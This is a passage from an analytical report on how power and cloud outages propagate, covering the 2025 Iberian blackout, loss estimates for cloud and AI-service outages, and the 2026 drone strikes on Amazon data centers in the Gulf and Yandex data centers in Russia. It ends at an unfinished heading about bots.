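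The Iberian outage also cut fixed and mobile service in parts of Morocco, although the country had no similar power cut, according to Communications Daily's *Iberian Power Outage Shows How Interconnected Networks Are* (2025).

To estimate how many exchange points a grid failure could take down, Shreedhar and colleagues mapped 20,085 high-voltage substations in continental Europe and the Nordic countries and linked 552 buildings that house exchange points to the three nearest substations. In the Netherlands, where operators publish the actual connections, one of the three was correct for 58 of the 61 buildings they could check. An exchange point often operates from several buildings, so the researchers counted each location separately. Half of the locations would lose power if the most widely shared 16 percent of the connected substations failed. When the researchers shuffled the exchange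 points among the buildings, 34 percent had to fail to have the same effect, so the real map is more concentrated than a random one.

They then simulated the failure of the 5 percent of substations most central to the grid. This directly cut power to only 0.1 percent of the locations, but it also split the grid into islands. Counting the islands that went dark raised the share to between 9 and 52 percent. The range is wide because an island stays powered only if it can balance supply and demand. The islands formed when the European grid split in 2006 did so, while Italy in 2003 and Iberia in 2025 did not. A list of the sites closest to the initial fault would have missed nearly all of the damage in either case.

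Backup sites can fail in the same outage. When the researchers withdrew test addresses from one city at a time, a median of two thirds of the traffic moved to the four nearest sites, which in continental Europe are often on the same grid. Abdu Jyothi (2023), in *Characterizing the Role of Power Grids in Internet Resilience*, similarly cautions that cloud regions that look independent on a provider's map may fail together if they share a grid.

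The blackout also tested the simulation's rule for how long a building stays on. The rule assumes 12 hours, the fuel reserve an industry standard requires. Spain's grid took 16 hours to return, so under the rule, 13 exchange points that operate only from Spain go offline. But eight data center operators kept their Iberian sites running, either because they had larger fuel reserves or because local power came back early. The rule was too pessimistic about fuel, but it does not account for generator failures. Hohlfeld and colleagues found that hours into the blackout, generators at one major data center began to fail and parts of the building lost power. This disrupted internet routing worldwide more than the national blackout had.

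Shreedhar and colleagues also looked for the ten substations where backup power would help most. Against an attacker who disables ten substations, their selection reduced the loss by 72 percent, compared with 52 percent for the best simple ranking. This assumes that a substation with backup power survives the attack. The best selection depended on the threat. One set that worked well against an accidental grid split gave no protection against the attacker. A government that prepared only for a repeat of the Iberian blackout could therefore spend its money on substations that an attacker would not target.

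### Observed and predicted losses

Lloyd's had estimated a loss of $5.9 billion if the largest cloud provider failed for half a day to a day. The Amazon outage lasted 14.5 hours, but Parametrix's estimate of the loss is only about a tenth as large. Most of the gap is probably because Lloyd's assumed that every region would fail, while Amazon had trouble mainly in one. If that region carried a third of Amazon's business (an invented share), the Lloyd's figure would shrink to about $2 billion, still three to four times Parametrix's estimate. Machines in that region that kept running could explain much of the remaining difference. Cloud use has grown since 2018, which should have increased the real loss, so either the scenario was pessimistic for this kind of outage or Parametrix's estimate is low.

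The CrowdStrike failure is a better test of which sectors suffer. Parametrix estimated that health care lost $1.94 billion and banking $1.15 billion, together 57 percent of its total. In the Lloyd's scenario, health care and several other industries together accounted for 0.2 percent of losses. The events differ because CrowdStrike disabled companies' own computers as well as machines in the cloud, but the accident supports the objection to measuring losses by online orders.

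The totals agree by coincidence. Lloyd's modeled an outage of three to six days and estimated that the Fortune 1000 would lose about $5.4 billion, the same as Parametrix's figure for the Fortune 500. An analyst who compared only the totals might have concluded that the model was accurate.

A blackout in Chile on 25 February 2025 offers a check on electricity scenarios. *Zero Energy Day* (Gonzales, Ito and Reguant, 2026) uses daily card payments and tax records to compare the days around the blackout with the same period in earlier years. It estimates that each megawatt-hour of missing electricity cost $1,118 to $2,170. The *Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix and colleagues) used $10,000 per megawatt-hour for its low estimate, an $820 billion loss from three months of shortages. With the Chilean values, that loss would be $92 billion to $178 billion.

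The *Playbook* could still be right, because Chileans have lower incomes than Americans, card payments leave out much of what a blackout costs, and most customers had power again around midnight. But a reader should treat a price per megawatt-hour as uncertain by a factor of several, even assuming the blackout happens.

### How far substitution lowers the loss

Economic activity in Chile fell by about 35 percent on the day of the blackout, but people made up for nearly half of the loss within four days. There are therefore two values per megawatt-hour, the lower of which accounts for this recovery. Shops that sell durable goods recovered well, while sellers of perishable or time-sensitive goods permanently lost more of their business.

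Rose, Oladosu and Liao had predicted a larger effect when they simulated a terrorist attack that cuts off all electricity in Los Angeles County for two weeks. The University of Southern California's *New Terrorist Study Analyzes Attacks on Ports and Power Grids* (2007) summarizes the results. Interrupted business would cost $20.5 billion if customers did nothing to adapt, but $2.8 billion if they adapted, a reduction of 86 percent. Rescheduling reduced the loss most, because a factory that loses two weeks of work can run extra shifts afterward. Customers also switched to other fuels, saved electricity and ran their own generators.

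The Spanish estimate falls roughly between these two cases. Los Angeles County has about 10 million people, so the simulated loss is $146 per person per day without adaptation and $20 with it. CEOE's estimate for Spain is about €33 per person for a blackout of less than a day. The figures are almost two decades apart, and the first day of an outage has different costs from the fourteenth, so the comparison shows only that the estimates are of a similar size.

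The 86 percent figure also leaves out what people spend on coping with an outage, such as generators, hotels and meals. Sue Wing, Rose and colleagues later included this spending when they modeled blackouts of up to two weeks in the Chicago area, according to USC Price School's *New research method provides deeper insights into the cost of power outages*. The loss reached $17.1 billion, and more than 70 percent of it came from this spending. If a company rents a generator for $80,000 to save $100,000 of production, it loses no production, but its total loss falls by only a fifth.

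In the surveys behind the model, 71 percent of large companies had backup power, compared with 22 percent of small businesses and 12 percent of households. In *A Method to estimate the economy-wide consequences*, Sue Wing, Larsen and colleagues found that doubling the share of customers with backup power would reduce the loss by 11 to 14 percent, and would help least in the longest blackouts.

Some computing can also wait. After the Amazon outage, Lambda worked through its backlog within hours. But catching up requires spare capacity, which AI data centers often lack. A center that normally runs at 60 percent of capacity and loses a full day can catch up in a day and a half. At 90 percent, it needs nine days, because only a tenth of its capacity is free for the backlog. Catching up also doesn't help with work that someone needed at a particular moment, such as advice during an operation.

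### Outages of AI services as natural experiments

None of the four accidents measures dependence on AI itself, because ordinary computing failed too. Outages of AI services come closer to measuring it. They begin without warning, so researchers can compare what people do during an outage with what they do at similar times when the service works.

Most of these studies look at stock trading, where records are precise to a fraction of a second. Cheng, Lin and Zhao found eight major ChatGPT outages during American trading hours between February and August 2023, lasting about two hours on average. Chong's *Generative AI and the stock market* reports that trading volume fell by roughly 10 percent. The drop appeared only about half an hour into an outage, which suggests that people were using ChatGPT to interpret information rather than to place orders. It was larger for companies with news that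 day, and larger among professional investors than among the public.

*When ChatGPT Stops Talking* (Xiaoxue He, 2026) examines private investors' trading in 2,340 stocks during 21 outages in 2023 and 2024. It compares each five-minute interval with the same time of day on the previous five trading days. Private investors' trading volume fell by 5.6 percent and their number of trades by 6.3 percent. Heavy use on days with company news or major economic announcements could both cause an outage and change trading, but the result held when the study excluded those days.

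A fall in activity is not always harmful. Prices were 9 percent less volatile during these outages and trading was slightly cheaper, which the study attributes to investors no longer receiving the same advice from the same model. But *Large Language Models, Price Discovery, and the Limits to Adoption* found signs that prices took longer to reflect new information. Both findings can be true if ChatGPT gives investors useful facts but also leads them to make the same mistakes. These outages are therefore a better measure of how much people use the service than of how much harm its absence does.

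Italy's ban on ChatGPT, which began on 31 March 2023, was a longer interruption, lasting about four weeks. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024) compared programmers in Italy with those in other European countries, using the daily work of more than 36,000 people on the code-sharing site GitHub. Experienced programmers became less productive at routine tasks, but less experienced ones briefly produced more and better code. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues, 2023) found that shares in the Italian companies most exposed to the technology did about 9 percent worse than those of less exposed ones. Share prices reflect investors' fears about the future, so this gap doesn't measure production lost in April.

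People may also keep some of what they learn from an AI tool. Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023), in *Generative AI at Work*, studied 5,179 customer support agents whose software suggested replies. The tool raised the number of problems they solved per hour by 14 percent on average. When the tool failed, agents who had used it still did better than before they got it.

All of this evidence is quickly becoming outdated. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, which covers more than 100,000 programmers, found that tools that complete a line of code raised the number of code changes by 40 percent. Adding autonomous agents brought the total increase to 180 percent, although the number of projects rose by only 50 percent. When ChatGPT went down in 2023, programmers lost an adviser, but an outage that stops a programmer's team of agents today may eliminate most of the day's output.

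More use does not automatically mean a bigger loss, because people also have more alternatives. If a is the share of work that needs AI and s is the share of that work that people can move to another service, an outage at one provider stops

a(1 − s)

of all work. Suppose a was 20 percent and s was 50 percent in 2023, so that an outage stopped 10 percent. If a has since tripled and s has not changed, the figure is now 30 percent. If s has risen to 80 percent, it is only 12 percent. But if several providers fail together, s may drop to zero, and 60 percent of the work stops.

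Lu, Xu and Vulicevic have designed a study that could help measure this difference. According to LeCompte's *Do LLM Outages Affect the Stock Market?*, they separate outages at one provider from outages at several, using data on ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini up to November 2025.

Researchers will have many outages to study. ICT Business' *AI Platform Outages Surge as Adoption Grows* reports that four major AI apps had 6 days of serious disruption in the first quarter of 2025 and 51 in the first quarter of 2026, counting days when users reported more than ten times the usual number of problems. Claude accounted for 39 of the 51.

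AI services can also fail without stopping. *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services* (2025), based on incidents at Microsoft, classified half of them as poor performance and 14.5 percent as invalid results. People rather than automatic monitors detected 38 percent of the incidents, compared with 14 percent for other cloud services, and engineers took about 70 percent longer to bring the AI incidents under control than those in other services. A study that counts only complete outages misses poor performance and invalid results, including any wrong answers that people acted on.

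### What an attacker could do differently

Accidental outages happen at arbitrary times, but an attacker can choose when to cause one. The Amazon outage began just before midnight on a Sunday in California, and the database was back before six on Monday morning in New York. An attacker who wanted to disrupt American companies could have waited until noon. The Iberian blackout came at midday on a working Monday, which was bad for business, but the spring weather was mild. The same blackout during a January freeze would have endangered many more people.

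Accidental outages also seldom recur before people have recovered from the last one. Suppose a data center has fuel for 48 hours and loses power for 40, leaving 8 hours of fuel. If the power returns for a day and trucks deliver another 24 hours' worth, the center has 32 hours of fuel when an attacker cuts the power again. A second 40-hour outage will then shut it down, although it could have survived either outage alone. Repeated outages also make rescheduling less effective, because a factory cannot make up for lost shifts while it is losing new ones.

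After an accident, nobody is trying to obstruct the repairs either. Amazon's engineers could concentrate on fixing the fault, and Spain restarted its grid with help from France and Morocco. An attacker could target the repair tools or the connections to neighboring grids, or damage the equipment too badly to restart.

An attack would not necessarily be worse than these accidents. CrowdStrike's software had privileged access to millions of computers, more than most attackers could get, and analysts study these four cases because they were unusually large. Many attacks fail or affect only a single site. The accidents are most useful for checking the later links in a scenario, such as how long a hospital can operate with paper records, and least useful for checking the links that an adversary controls.

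## The strikes on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf, March 2026

These strikes provide evidence of how a cloud provider copes with repeated enemy attacks, which accidental outages cannot. In the first two days of March 2026, Iranian drones directly hit two Amazon data centers in the United Arab Emirates, and another drone landed near a site in Bahrain and damaged it. More damage followed in Bahrain that spring. In September, Amazon concluded that it could not restore some of its customers' data.

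*Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery in Bahrain* (Markovic, 2026) describes the strikes as retaliation for a joint American and Israeli campaign against Iran. Gulf states that host American bases became targets.

The most detailed record is the public status log that AWS (2026), Amazon's cloud division, kept for its customers, but outsiders can check little of it. According to DW, the German broadcaster, the investigative group Bellingcat found evidence that Emirati authorities repeatedly played down the impact of Iranian drones. Official silence about damage is therefore weak evidence that there was none.

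### The first two days

Amazon has one cloud region in the Emirates and another in Bahrain, each with three availability zones. The Emirati zones can be called A, B and C.

At about 4:30 p.m. local time on Sunday, what Amazon then called "objects" struck a data center in zone A and started a fire. The fire department cut off the main power and the generators while it fought the fire, so the backup supply could not keep the site running.

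Applications that ran in several zones kept working, but some of the tools for managing machines failed across the whole region. Customers could start replacement machines in zones B and C, but they could not move the internet addresses of their failed machines to the new ones until about six on Monday morning. Demand for machines in the two working zones was so high that Amazon warned of delays and told customers to try other machine types.

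Zone B lost power at about ten, four hours after the addresses became movable. Pingoru's *Amazon Web Services incident* (2026), a time-stamped copy of the Bahrain log, shows that Amazon began investigating errors in a Bahrain zone within minutes of the trouble in zone B.

With two of its three zones down, the Emirati region could not start new machines. Amazon's main storage service, S3, and its database service, DynamoDB, began to fail, and many other Amazon services depend on them. webhosting.today (2026) counted 19 disrupted services in one snapshot of the status page, including the website customers use to control their machines.

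Amazon confirmed that drones were responsible early on Tuesday, almost 36 hours after the first strike. It had not said so before, according to Bloomberg's *Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). In its log on Sunday, Amazon described a power problem in one zone and advised customers to use the other zones or another region. Anyone who moved from zone A to zone B had to move again on Monday. Customers would have had a stronger reason to leave the region at once if they had known that zone A had been attacked, although Sunday's news was already full of strikes on the Emirates.

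### Banks, payments and taxis

The table separates effects that companies themselves linked to Amazon from those with a less certain cause.

| Organization | What happened | Link to the damaged sites |
|---|---|---|
| Kong, MongoDB and Snowflake (business software) | Errors or outages for their customers in the region | The companies' own notices |
| Careem (rides and food delivery), Talabat (food delivery), Alaan and Hubpay (payments), Sarwa (trading) | Outages or slow service, then recovery within about three days | News reports |
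| Abu Dhabi Commercial Bank | App and contact center down from 2 March, and still down about two days later | The bank blamed a "region-wide IT disruption" |
| Emirates NBD and First Abu Dhabi Bank | Delays and intermittent faults | Unconfirmed |

IBTimes UK's *Amazon AWS Data Centres Hit by Iranian Drone Strikes* includes the banks' and payment companies' statements. The National's *Drone strikes damage Amazon data centres in UAE and Bahrain, disrupting services* says it was unclear whether the damage caused the banking outages, but later accounts often omit this. The damage is the most likely cause, since the banks had trouble at the same time as Amazon's other users, but a bank in a country under attack can also lose service for other reasons.

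EnterpriseAM's *AWS signals its Mideast services aren’t coming back online soon* lists the companies that recovered by moving to Amazon sites in Europe, the United States and Asia. EnterpriseAM, a business news service, was also offline, and it moved its website to another region and restored the missing data by hand from its own computers.

Most of these effects are first-order, which fits the finding of Van Eeten and colleagues that cascades tend to be short. The software companies are an exception. A shop that rents a database from MongoDB may not know that it runs on Amazon's machines, and so may never have considered how far away to keep copies of its data.

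### Claims about military AI

Haranas (2026), in *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes*, reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guard claimed responsibility and said it attacked Amazon for supporting the American military. Kahn (2026), in *Iran’s attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, quotes a different explanation from Iran's Fars News Agency, which claimed that Iran targeted the Bahrain site to identify what such centers do for the enemy's military and intelligence services. A drone strike is a poor way to find that out, so this was probably a justification rather than a motive.

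Several news organizations had reported that American forces used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, to make intelligence assessments and identify targets in Iran. Claude runs on Amazon's cloud, but that does not mean the military's copy ran in the Gulf. Amazon declined to comment on the Iranian claim. Jeremy Kahn wrote on 9 March that it was not known whether the strikes had affected any military computing. The disruption to civilian services is much better documented.

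In July, after a ceasefire had collapsed, Iranian state media went further and claimed that missiles had "destroyed" the Bahrain site (Tom's Hardware, *Amazon data center in Bahrain struck and destroyed by Iranian cruise missiles*). The outage record cannot confirm this because the region was already offline and customers would have noticed no difference.

### Why three zones were not enough

When AWS opened its Emirati region, it said the zones were far enough apart to reduce the risk of one event affecting the whole region, but close enough for applications to switch quickly between them. That distance makes sense for a fire or a local power fault, but a country at war can attack one zone one day and another the next, and zones close enough to work together are usually within reach of the same campaign.

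AWS states that S3 can withstand the total loss of one zone, and S3 did so on Sunday. The loss of a second zone, B, exceeded that limit, so even customers who had spread their work across zones as Amazon recommends could lose service.

Capacity would have been a problem even if the software had handled the failures. Under N-1 planning, three equal zones together carry up to two zones' worth of work, so if two fail, the third may be able to carry only half of that work.

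Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, attributes the failure to simultaneous damage at several sites. That is true of zone B and the Bahrain zone, but zone A had failed more than 17 hours earlier. The gap matters because customers could use that time.

In Bahrain they had much longer. Alkira's *Issues with AWS services in the ME-CENTRAL-1 Region* (2026), a notice the network company posted on 24 March, reported trouble in a second Bahrain zone. Amazon dates that zone's disruption to April, and Tangermann's *Iran Drone Strikes on Amazon Data Centers Are Permanently Deleting Customer Data* (2026) reports that drones struck Amazon's Bahrain sites again that month. Both dates could be right if the zone had problems in March and failed completely after the April strikes.

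On either date, customers had at least three weeks after the first failure to move. Amazon had advised them on 2 March to consider backing up their data outside the region. It said in a September statement, reproduced in Sentivel's *Is Amazon Web Services down?*, that most customers moved before the region became unavailable. Spare zones delayed the Bahrain region's outage long enough for those customers to leave.

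A copy in another region helped only if that region was outside the war. Kong's engineers tried to move their service from the Emirates to Bahrain, but critical Amazon services were not responding there either, according to Kong's *Major outage in Konnect Middle East region* (2026). By Monday evening they had a limited version running that let customers read their settings but not change them. A plan that listed Bahrain as the backup for the Emirates would have passed an ordinary audit, since the two regions are in different countries.

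Some customers also could not lawfully move to a working region abroad. Christian describes data residency rules that require government agencies, banks and hospitals to keep data inside the country. Rinaldi and colleagues would call this a logical dependency, because a law rather than a physical connection tied the service to the damaged site. Christian names no organization that stayed offline for this reason, so it is unclear how much of the disruption these rules caused. Governments could allow encrypted copies abroad for emergencies, but this would also put the data within reach of foreign courts and spies.

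### From "at least a day" to permanent loss

Amazon's recovery estimates grew longer as the war went on.

| Date | Emirates | Bahrain | Amazon's estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March | Zone A down | Normal | Multiple hours |
| 2 March | Zones A and B down | One zone down | At least a day |
| 30 April | Region unreliable | Region unavailable | Several months |
| 15 September | Data held only in zone A lost; work continues on B and C | Data held only in the region lost | No date |

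The estimate of 2 March was correct as a minimum, but it was a poor basis for planning because customers had no other figure. A company that could work from paper records for three days might have decided to wait. A range with probabilities, such as a 50 percent chance of more than a week, would have been more useful, even if it later proved too optimistic.

Comparing that estimate with the result in September is also slightly unfair, because Amazon's engineers were estimating the repair time for one round of damage and Bahrain suffered at least one more. The comparison is fairer for zone A, where the public log records no later strike. In early March, Amazon attributed the delay to the need to repair the building, cooling and power systems, coordinate with local authorities, and keep staff safe. Most cascade models include repairs, but few account for a war making it unsafe to start them.

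News reports of the final losses differ. Geo News' *Amazon says unable to reactivate UAE, Bahrain data centres* (2026) refers to several sites, while the Council on Foreign Relations' *Ukraine’s Attacks on Russian Data Centers Lay Bare a Global Risk* refers to data at two of the damaged facilities. Amazon's statements cover one zone in the Emirates and the entire Bahrain region. Much of the confusion comes from treating a facility, a zone and a region as the same thing. A zone can contain several data centers, and a region can become unusable even if one of its buildings is undamaged.

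In March, Amazon described Zone C as operating normally, apart from some services that depended on the other two zones. In September, it listed C among the affected zones. The public log does not explain the change and has no entry between 3 March and 30 April, when Amazon was contacting affected customers directly. Tom's Hardware reported on an internal Amazon memo that described some zones in both regions as "hard down" and others as impaired but functioning. Zone C may have been one of the impaired zones, either because it depended on A and B or because of damage that Amazon has not described.

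Amazon also states that "most" customers resumed work elsewhere, which could mean 55 percent or 99 percent. Lopez and Nkameni's outage formula assumes that a customer's losses end soon after the provider recovers. It therefore leaves out the main loss for customers whose only copy of their data was in zone A or Bahrain, since a new building will not bring back their records. Customers who moved permanently were no longer affected by the length of Amazon's outage once they had finished moving.

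### How outage records hide the worst cases

The strikes also show a problem with using outage databases for base rates. Pingoru lists the Bahrain incident as resolved on 21 April, after 50 days, but Amazon described the region as unavailable nine days later. MongoDB marked its own incident as resolved on 3 September to tidy its status page, while explaining in *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) that the problem was continuing. An analyst who downloaded only the dates would conclude that both outages had ended.

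Sentivel gives Amazon's average time to resolve an incident as 1.8 hours, on the same page as the two unresolved Gulf outages. An average of this kind leaves out anything still broken. Suppose that it covers the nine incidents Sentivel counted in the previous 90 days, which would total about 16 hours. Adding two outages of 198 days each, the time from the first strike to Amazon's September statement, raises the average to

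(16 + 2 × 198 × 24) ÷ 11 ≈ 865 hours,

or 36 days. Neither average describes a typical outage. The short one suits a company deciding how many support staff it needs overnight, but a company deciding where to keep its only backup has to look at the longest outages individually.

### Insurance, building plans and new threats

The slower effects are harder to attribute to the strikes. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that insuring data centers in the Gulf has become more expensive, but gives no figure. Forecasters could use actual premiums to estimate risk. If an insurer charges $20 million a year to cover a $1 billion site against total loss, it presumably thinks the yearly chance of losing the site is below 2 percent, since the premium also has to cover the insurer's costs.

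The largest building project in the area is an AI campus in Abu Dhabi with a planned capacity of five gigawatts. One gigawatt of that was planned for Stargate UAE, a site for OpenAI. The National (2026) reported in June that Stargate UAE was on track and that the UAE had received its first Nvidia chips in May.

By September, Emirati officials had announced a revision of the plan after the Iranian attacks, according to Tangermann. A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations said only that the project was "reportedly under review". Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* adds that the Emirates was considering underground data centers. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that building deep underground takes three to five times as long, so even a site that is never hit could open years late.

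Other pressures also affected these plans. According to The Washington Post's *Middle East’s data centre push endures under the cloud of war*, OpenAI had pulled back from other Stargate sites abroad and stopped using the name for newer projects, though it said it was still making good progress in the Emirates. Just Security notes that even before the war, Saudi officials had begun to emphasize AI applications over training new models. A study that blamed the strikes for every delay in the Gulf would therefore overstate their effect.

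In Semafor's *The risk-off sentiment in Gulf data centers may be overblown* (19 March 2026), investors predicted that businesses would spread their data over more places, that Europe would benefit, and that the Emirates would stay active but might look abroad for sites. This forecast has held up fairly well so far. Amazon has said it will replace its damaged equipment in the Emirates, and companies such as Careem moved their work without leaving Amazon.

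Iran has continued to threaten data centers. DataCentreNews UK describes an earlier message in which Iran threatened to attack the Stargate site if the United States struck Iranian power plants and desalination facilities. In October, Iran's security chief warned that data centers and undersea cables would be targets if fighting resumed. *Superintelligence Strategy* describes a state attacking data centers to stop a rival's AI project, but Iran threatened them as valuable American-linked property, so a data center with no advanced AI in it could also be a target.

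### What earlier warnings had specified

A warning is most useful if it specifies the place, the means of attack, the number of sites and how long they will be out of service. The table compares two scenarios published before the strikes, and the limit Amazon had set for its storage service, on these four points.

| Source | Place | Means | Number of sites | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lloyd's (2018) | None | Any cause | All regions of one provider | Half a day to 11 days |
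| Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) | Rival states' AI projects | Sabotage, cyberattacks or physical strikes | None | None |
| Amazon's limit for S3 | Every region | Any cause | One zone | None |

Lloyd's was roughly right about the number of sites, because it did not assume the other zones would survive. But it assumed that service would return within days and left out lost client data. Hendrycks and colleagues were right about the means of attack but expected a different motive. The Daejeon fire of 2025, which also destroyed equipment and files, was a better guide to the later stages than either scenario. None of the three included higher insurance prices, laws against moving data or changes to building plans.

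There was also at least one academic warning, a recent study in the journal *Risk Analysis* coauthored by Zachary Kallenborn of King's College London. Jeremy Kahn writes that it treats data centers and undersea cables as possible global choke points. Kallenborn spoke to senior officials in many countries and concluded that almost none of them were studying such risks systematically. In Kahn's summary, the study identifies a type of target but not a place or a length of outage. Such a warning can persuade a government to start planning, but a bank in Abu Dhabi could not have used it to choose where to keep its backups.

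Ginger Matchett of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told Egypt Independent after the strikes that protection for data centers had mostly focused on cyberattacks rather than drones or missiles. The scenarios Al Neyadi published in April still had that focus.

The strikes also settle a question of the kind a forecasting tournament might have asked, namely whether a physical attack would keep a large provider's data center offline for at least 24 hours in 2026. Take the two forecasters from the earlier example, who gave yearly chances of 5 percent and 1 percent. After twenty quiet years, the second has the better total Brier score, 0.002 against 0.05. After 2026 the totals are

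20 × 0.0025 + 0.95² ≈ 0.95

20 × 0.0001 + 0.99² ≈ 0.98,

so the first forecaster is now ahead. One event reverses a ranking that took two decades to build up, which says as much about how little the ranking was worth as about either forecaster.

A company in the Emirates could have prepared for the outage without forecasting the strikes. Before March 2026, it could have learned from public sources that Amazon's storage was built to survive the loss of one of the region's three zones, and that Amazon's other Gulf region was in Bahrain, which also hosted American forces. It could have asked what would happen if a war disabled two zones at home and the backup in Bahrain. If no data residency rules prevented it, the company could have kept a copy of its data in Europe, the same step Amazon recommended on the second day of the outage.

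## The strikes on Yandex's data centers, October 2026

About six months after the strikes in the Gulf, data centers became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine. Russia attacked several in Kyiv in September 2026. In October, Ukrainian drones hit three of Yandex's six main data centers within four days. Yandex, a Russian company, runs a search engine, taxis, food delivery, payments and a large cloud service. It had regularly practiced for the loss of one data center.

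### The strikes on Kyiv in September

NV's *Russia intensifies strikes on Ukraine's digital infrastructure* (2026) summarizes an assessment by the Institute for the Study of War, an American research organization. The institute found that Russia had stepped up its attacks on data centers and telecommunications since mid-September, and thought the Kremlin was looking for other ways to defeat Ukraine after battlefield setbacks. Russia's Defense Ministry gave a narrower reason, claiming that two of the sites provided fast internet to the Ukrainian armed forces, according to Xinhua's *Russian Defense Ministry says strikes hit data centers serving Ukrainian military* (2026). Both explanations could be true, since a telecommunications company can serve soldiers and households from the same building.

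Ukraine's digital ministry said the attacks of 23 September disrupted the internet for about 100,000 households in and around Kyiv (Nelon, *Russian Strikes Hit Ukrainian Data Centers, Disrupting Internet for About 100,000 Households*, 2026). An attack two days later killed at least three people and injured seven (TechSpot, *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers as attacks disrupt internet access*, 2026). With winter approaching, the Ukrainian government also feared for the networks behind banks, payments and public services (Sauer, *Russia strikes at heart of Ukraine’s digital economy*, 2026).

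Similar strikes had very different effects, which a count of damaged buildings would have missed. Meduza's *Russia keeps attacking Ukrainian data centers, calling it a ‘mandatory digital detox’* (2026) describes two of them. On 25 September, Russian forces damaged a Datagroup data center, but the company said all its services kept running from backup sites. The next day they hit a Cosmonova data center, which had to shut down, and several television channels went off the air.

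### Three sites in four days

The first drones reached Yandex's data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, on the night of 8 October. They started a fire, and the whole site shut down. On 9 October, drones disabled several modules of a second data center, in Kaluga. On 11 October they hit a third, in the Vladimir region, which also stopped working. Ukraine called the strikes a response to the Russian attacks on its own data centers, according to Meduza's *Ukraine knocked out key Yandex data centers* (2026).

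The first strike alone caused widespread outages, although Yandex still had five other sites. This was partly because some companies rented machines only in Sasovo (Meduza's *Ukraine hit a data center operated by the Russian tech giant Yandex*). Those companies could not switch to another site unless their data and software were also there.

Yandex Cloud, the division that rents computers to other companies, switched to emergency mode only after the third strike. Meduza's *Ukrainian drone strikes have plunged Russia’s internet into crisis* reports that the analyst Eldar Murtazin took this to mean Yandex Cloud had run out of spare capacity. Yandex advised customers to arrange backups with three competitors.

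This advice works well when the problem lies within one company, but a military campaign can also hit its competitors. *Эксперт рассказал, благодаря чему "Яндекс" смог оперативно восстановить данные*, from the Russian state news outlet Вести.ru, quotes the head of an industry association as saying that drones had also attacked data centers of Sberbank, Russia's largest bank. Ветохин (2026), in *Восстановление после атак*, describes attacks on Russian data centers in both October and November. Customers who moved from Yandex to another Russian provider had a second copy, but it may have been exposed to the same campaign.

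### From payments to glucose monitors

The table lists the main effects Meduza reported and the most obvious fallback for each. The fallbacks are suggestions, except the bank card, which at least one user relied on.

| Service | What happened | Possible fallback |
|---|---|---|
| Yandex Pay | Users could not log in, and some said their money was frozen | A card from another bank |
| Taxis and food delivery | Users in Russia and several other countries could not order | Another app, or a telephone call |
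| Retail and restaurants | Supermarket chain Magnit and restaurant chain Vkusno i Tochka had outages | Buying in person |
| News sites | Several stopped loading | Other sites and messaging channels |
| Pulkovo airport, St. Petersburg | Users had trouble reaching its online services | Staff and screens at the airport |
| Continuous glucose monitoring | People with diabetes had trouble with the services they use | Finger-prick tests |

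Most of these are first-order effects, because the companies ran their services on Yandex's machines. Glucose monitoring is probably a second-order one. A patient wears a sensor that measures blood sugar every few minutes and sends the readings to a phone app. The company behind the app rents its computers from another company, which the patient may not know. A finger-prick test also measures blood sugar, but it can't wake a patient whose blood sugar falls at night.

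The payment outage affected people differently. One user wrote, "All my money's on Yandex, so I have no money for food." A journalist in The Moscow Times' *From Banking to Taxis, Ukraine's Data Center Strikes Disrupt Everyday Life* (2026) was also locked out of Yandex Pay, but he made most of his payments with another bank's card and found the episode funny. The newspaper concluded that many Russians had mostly suffered temporary inconvenience. Both accounts are consistent with that conclusion, but they don't show how many people had no second card.

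Users in Kazakhstan, Kyrgyzstan and Uzbekistan could not order taxis or food, and people in Armenia, Belarus and Serbia reported similar problems. Yandex had set up servers in Kazakhstan in 2024, but these were evidently not enough to keep its taxi app working there. The app may have depended on a login or dispatch system in Russia, much as some customers using Amazon's other cloud regions depended on a login system in Virginia during the October 2025 outage.

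Nobody has published a reliable estimate of the total cost, and calculating one would be difficult. The Moscow Times notes that Russians had already experienced fuel shortages, airport closures and disruptions to online shopping that year. A study that simply compared October's spending with September's could attribute some of those losses to the strikes on Yandex.

### Lost cloud services and lost AI computing

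One way to separate the two is to ask which services would have failed if only the AI chips had stopped. Payments, email, file storage and news sites would probably have kept working. Taxis are less clear, because dispatch software may use AI to match drivers with passengers and predict arrival times, but a company can also send the nearest free car without it. Yandex's voice assistant, Alice, was the clearest loss of an AI service, but it may have failed because of an ordinary database or login system, so its outage doesn't prove that the AI chips were out of action.

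The struck sites contained a good deal of AI hardware. *Суперкомпьютеры «Яндекса» не пострадали от атак беспилотников и заработают на других площадках* (2026), an article in the Russian trade publication ServerNews, reports that two supercomputers, Chervonenkis and Lyapunov, were in Sasovo and a third, Galushkin, was in Vladimir. Yandex started using them in 2020 and 2021. They contain Nvidia A100 chips, which were several years old when the strikes happened. In June 2026 the machines ranked 101st, 134th and 161st on the Top500, a list of the world's fastest supercomputers. Many companies do not submit their largest AI clusters to the list, so the ranks do not show how much of Yandex's AI computing these three machines provided.

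For more than two weeks, outsiders did not know whether they had survived. On 26 October, Yandex said all three were undamaged and that it had moved them from the struck sites and was installing them elsewhere. It still planned to use them for its services and for training language models. No outside inspection has confirmed this, but the company will find it hard to hide a large loss of computing for long if it keeps releasing new models.

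Undamaged chips are of no use in a building without power, cooling or a network connection. If the two machines in Sasovo stopped on 8 October, they had been idle for 18 days when Yandex made its announcement and had lost about 5 percent of a year's computing. They also needed time to restart at the new sites. This may have delayed a training run by weeks, but it would not have stopped people from making everyday payments. The effects that people noticed in October came mostly from disruption to ordinary cloud services.

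There is no sign that Ukraine chose the sites for their AI hardware. Ukraine said the strikes were retaliation, and the sites also handled payments and taxi orders.

### The claim about bots

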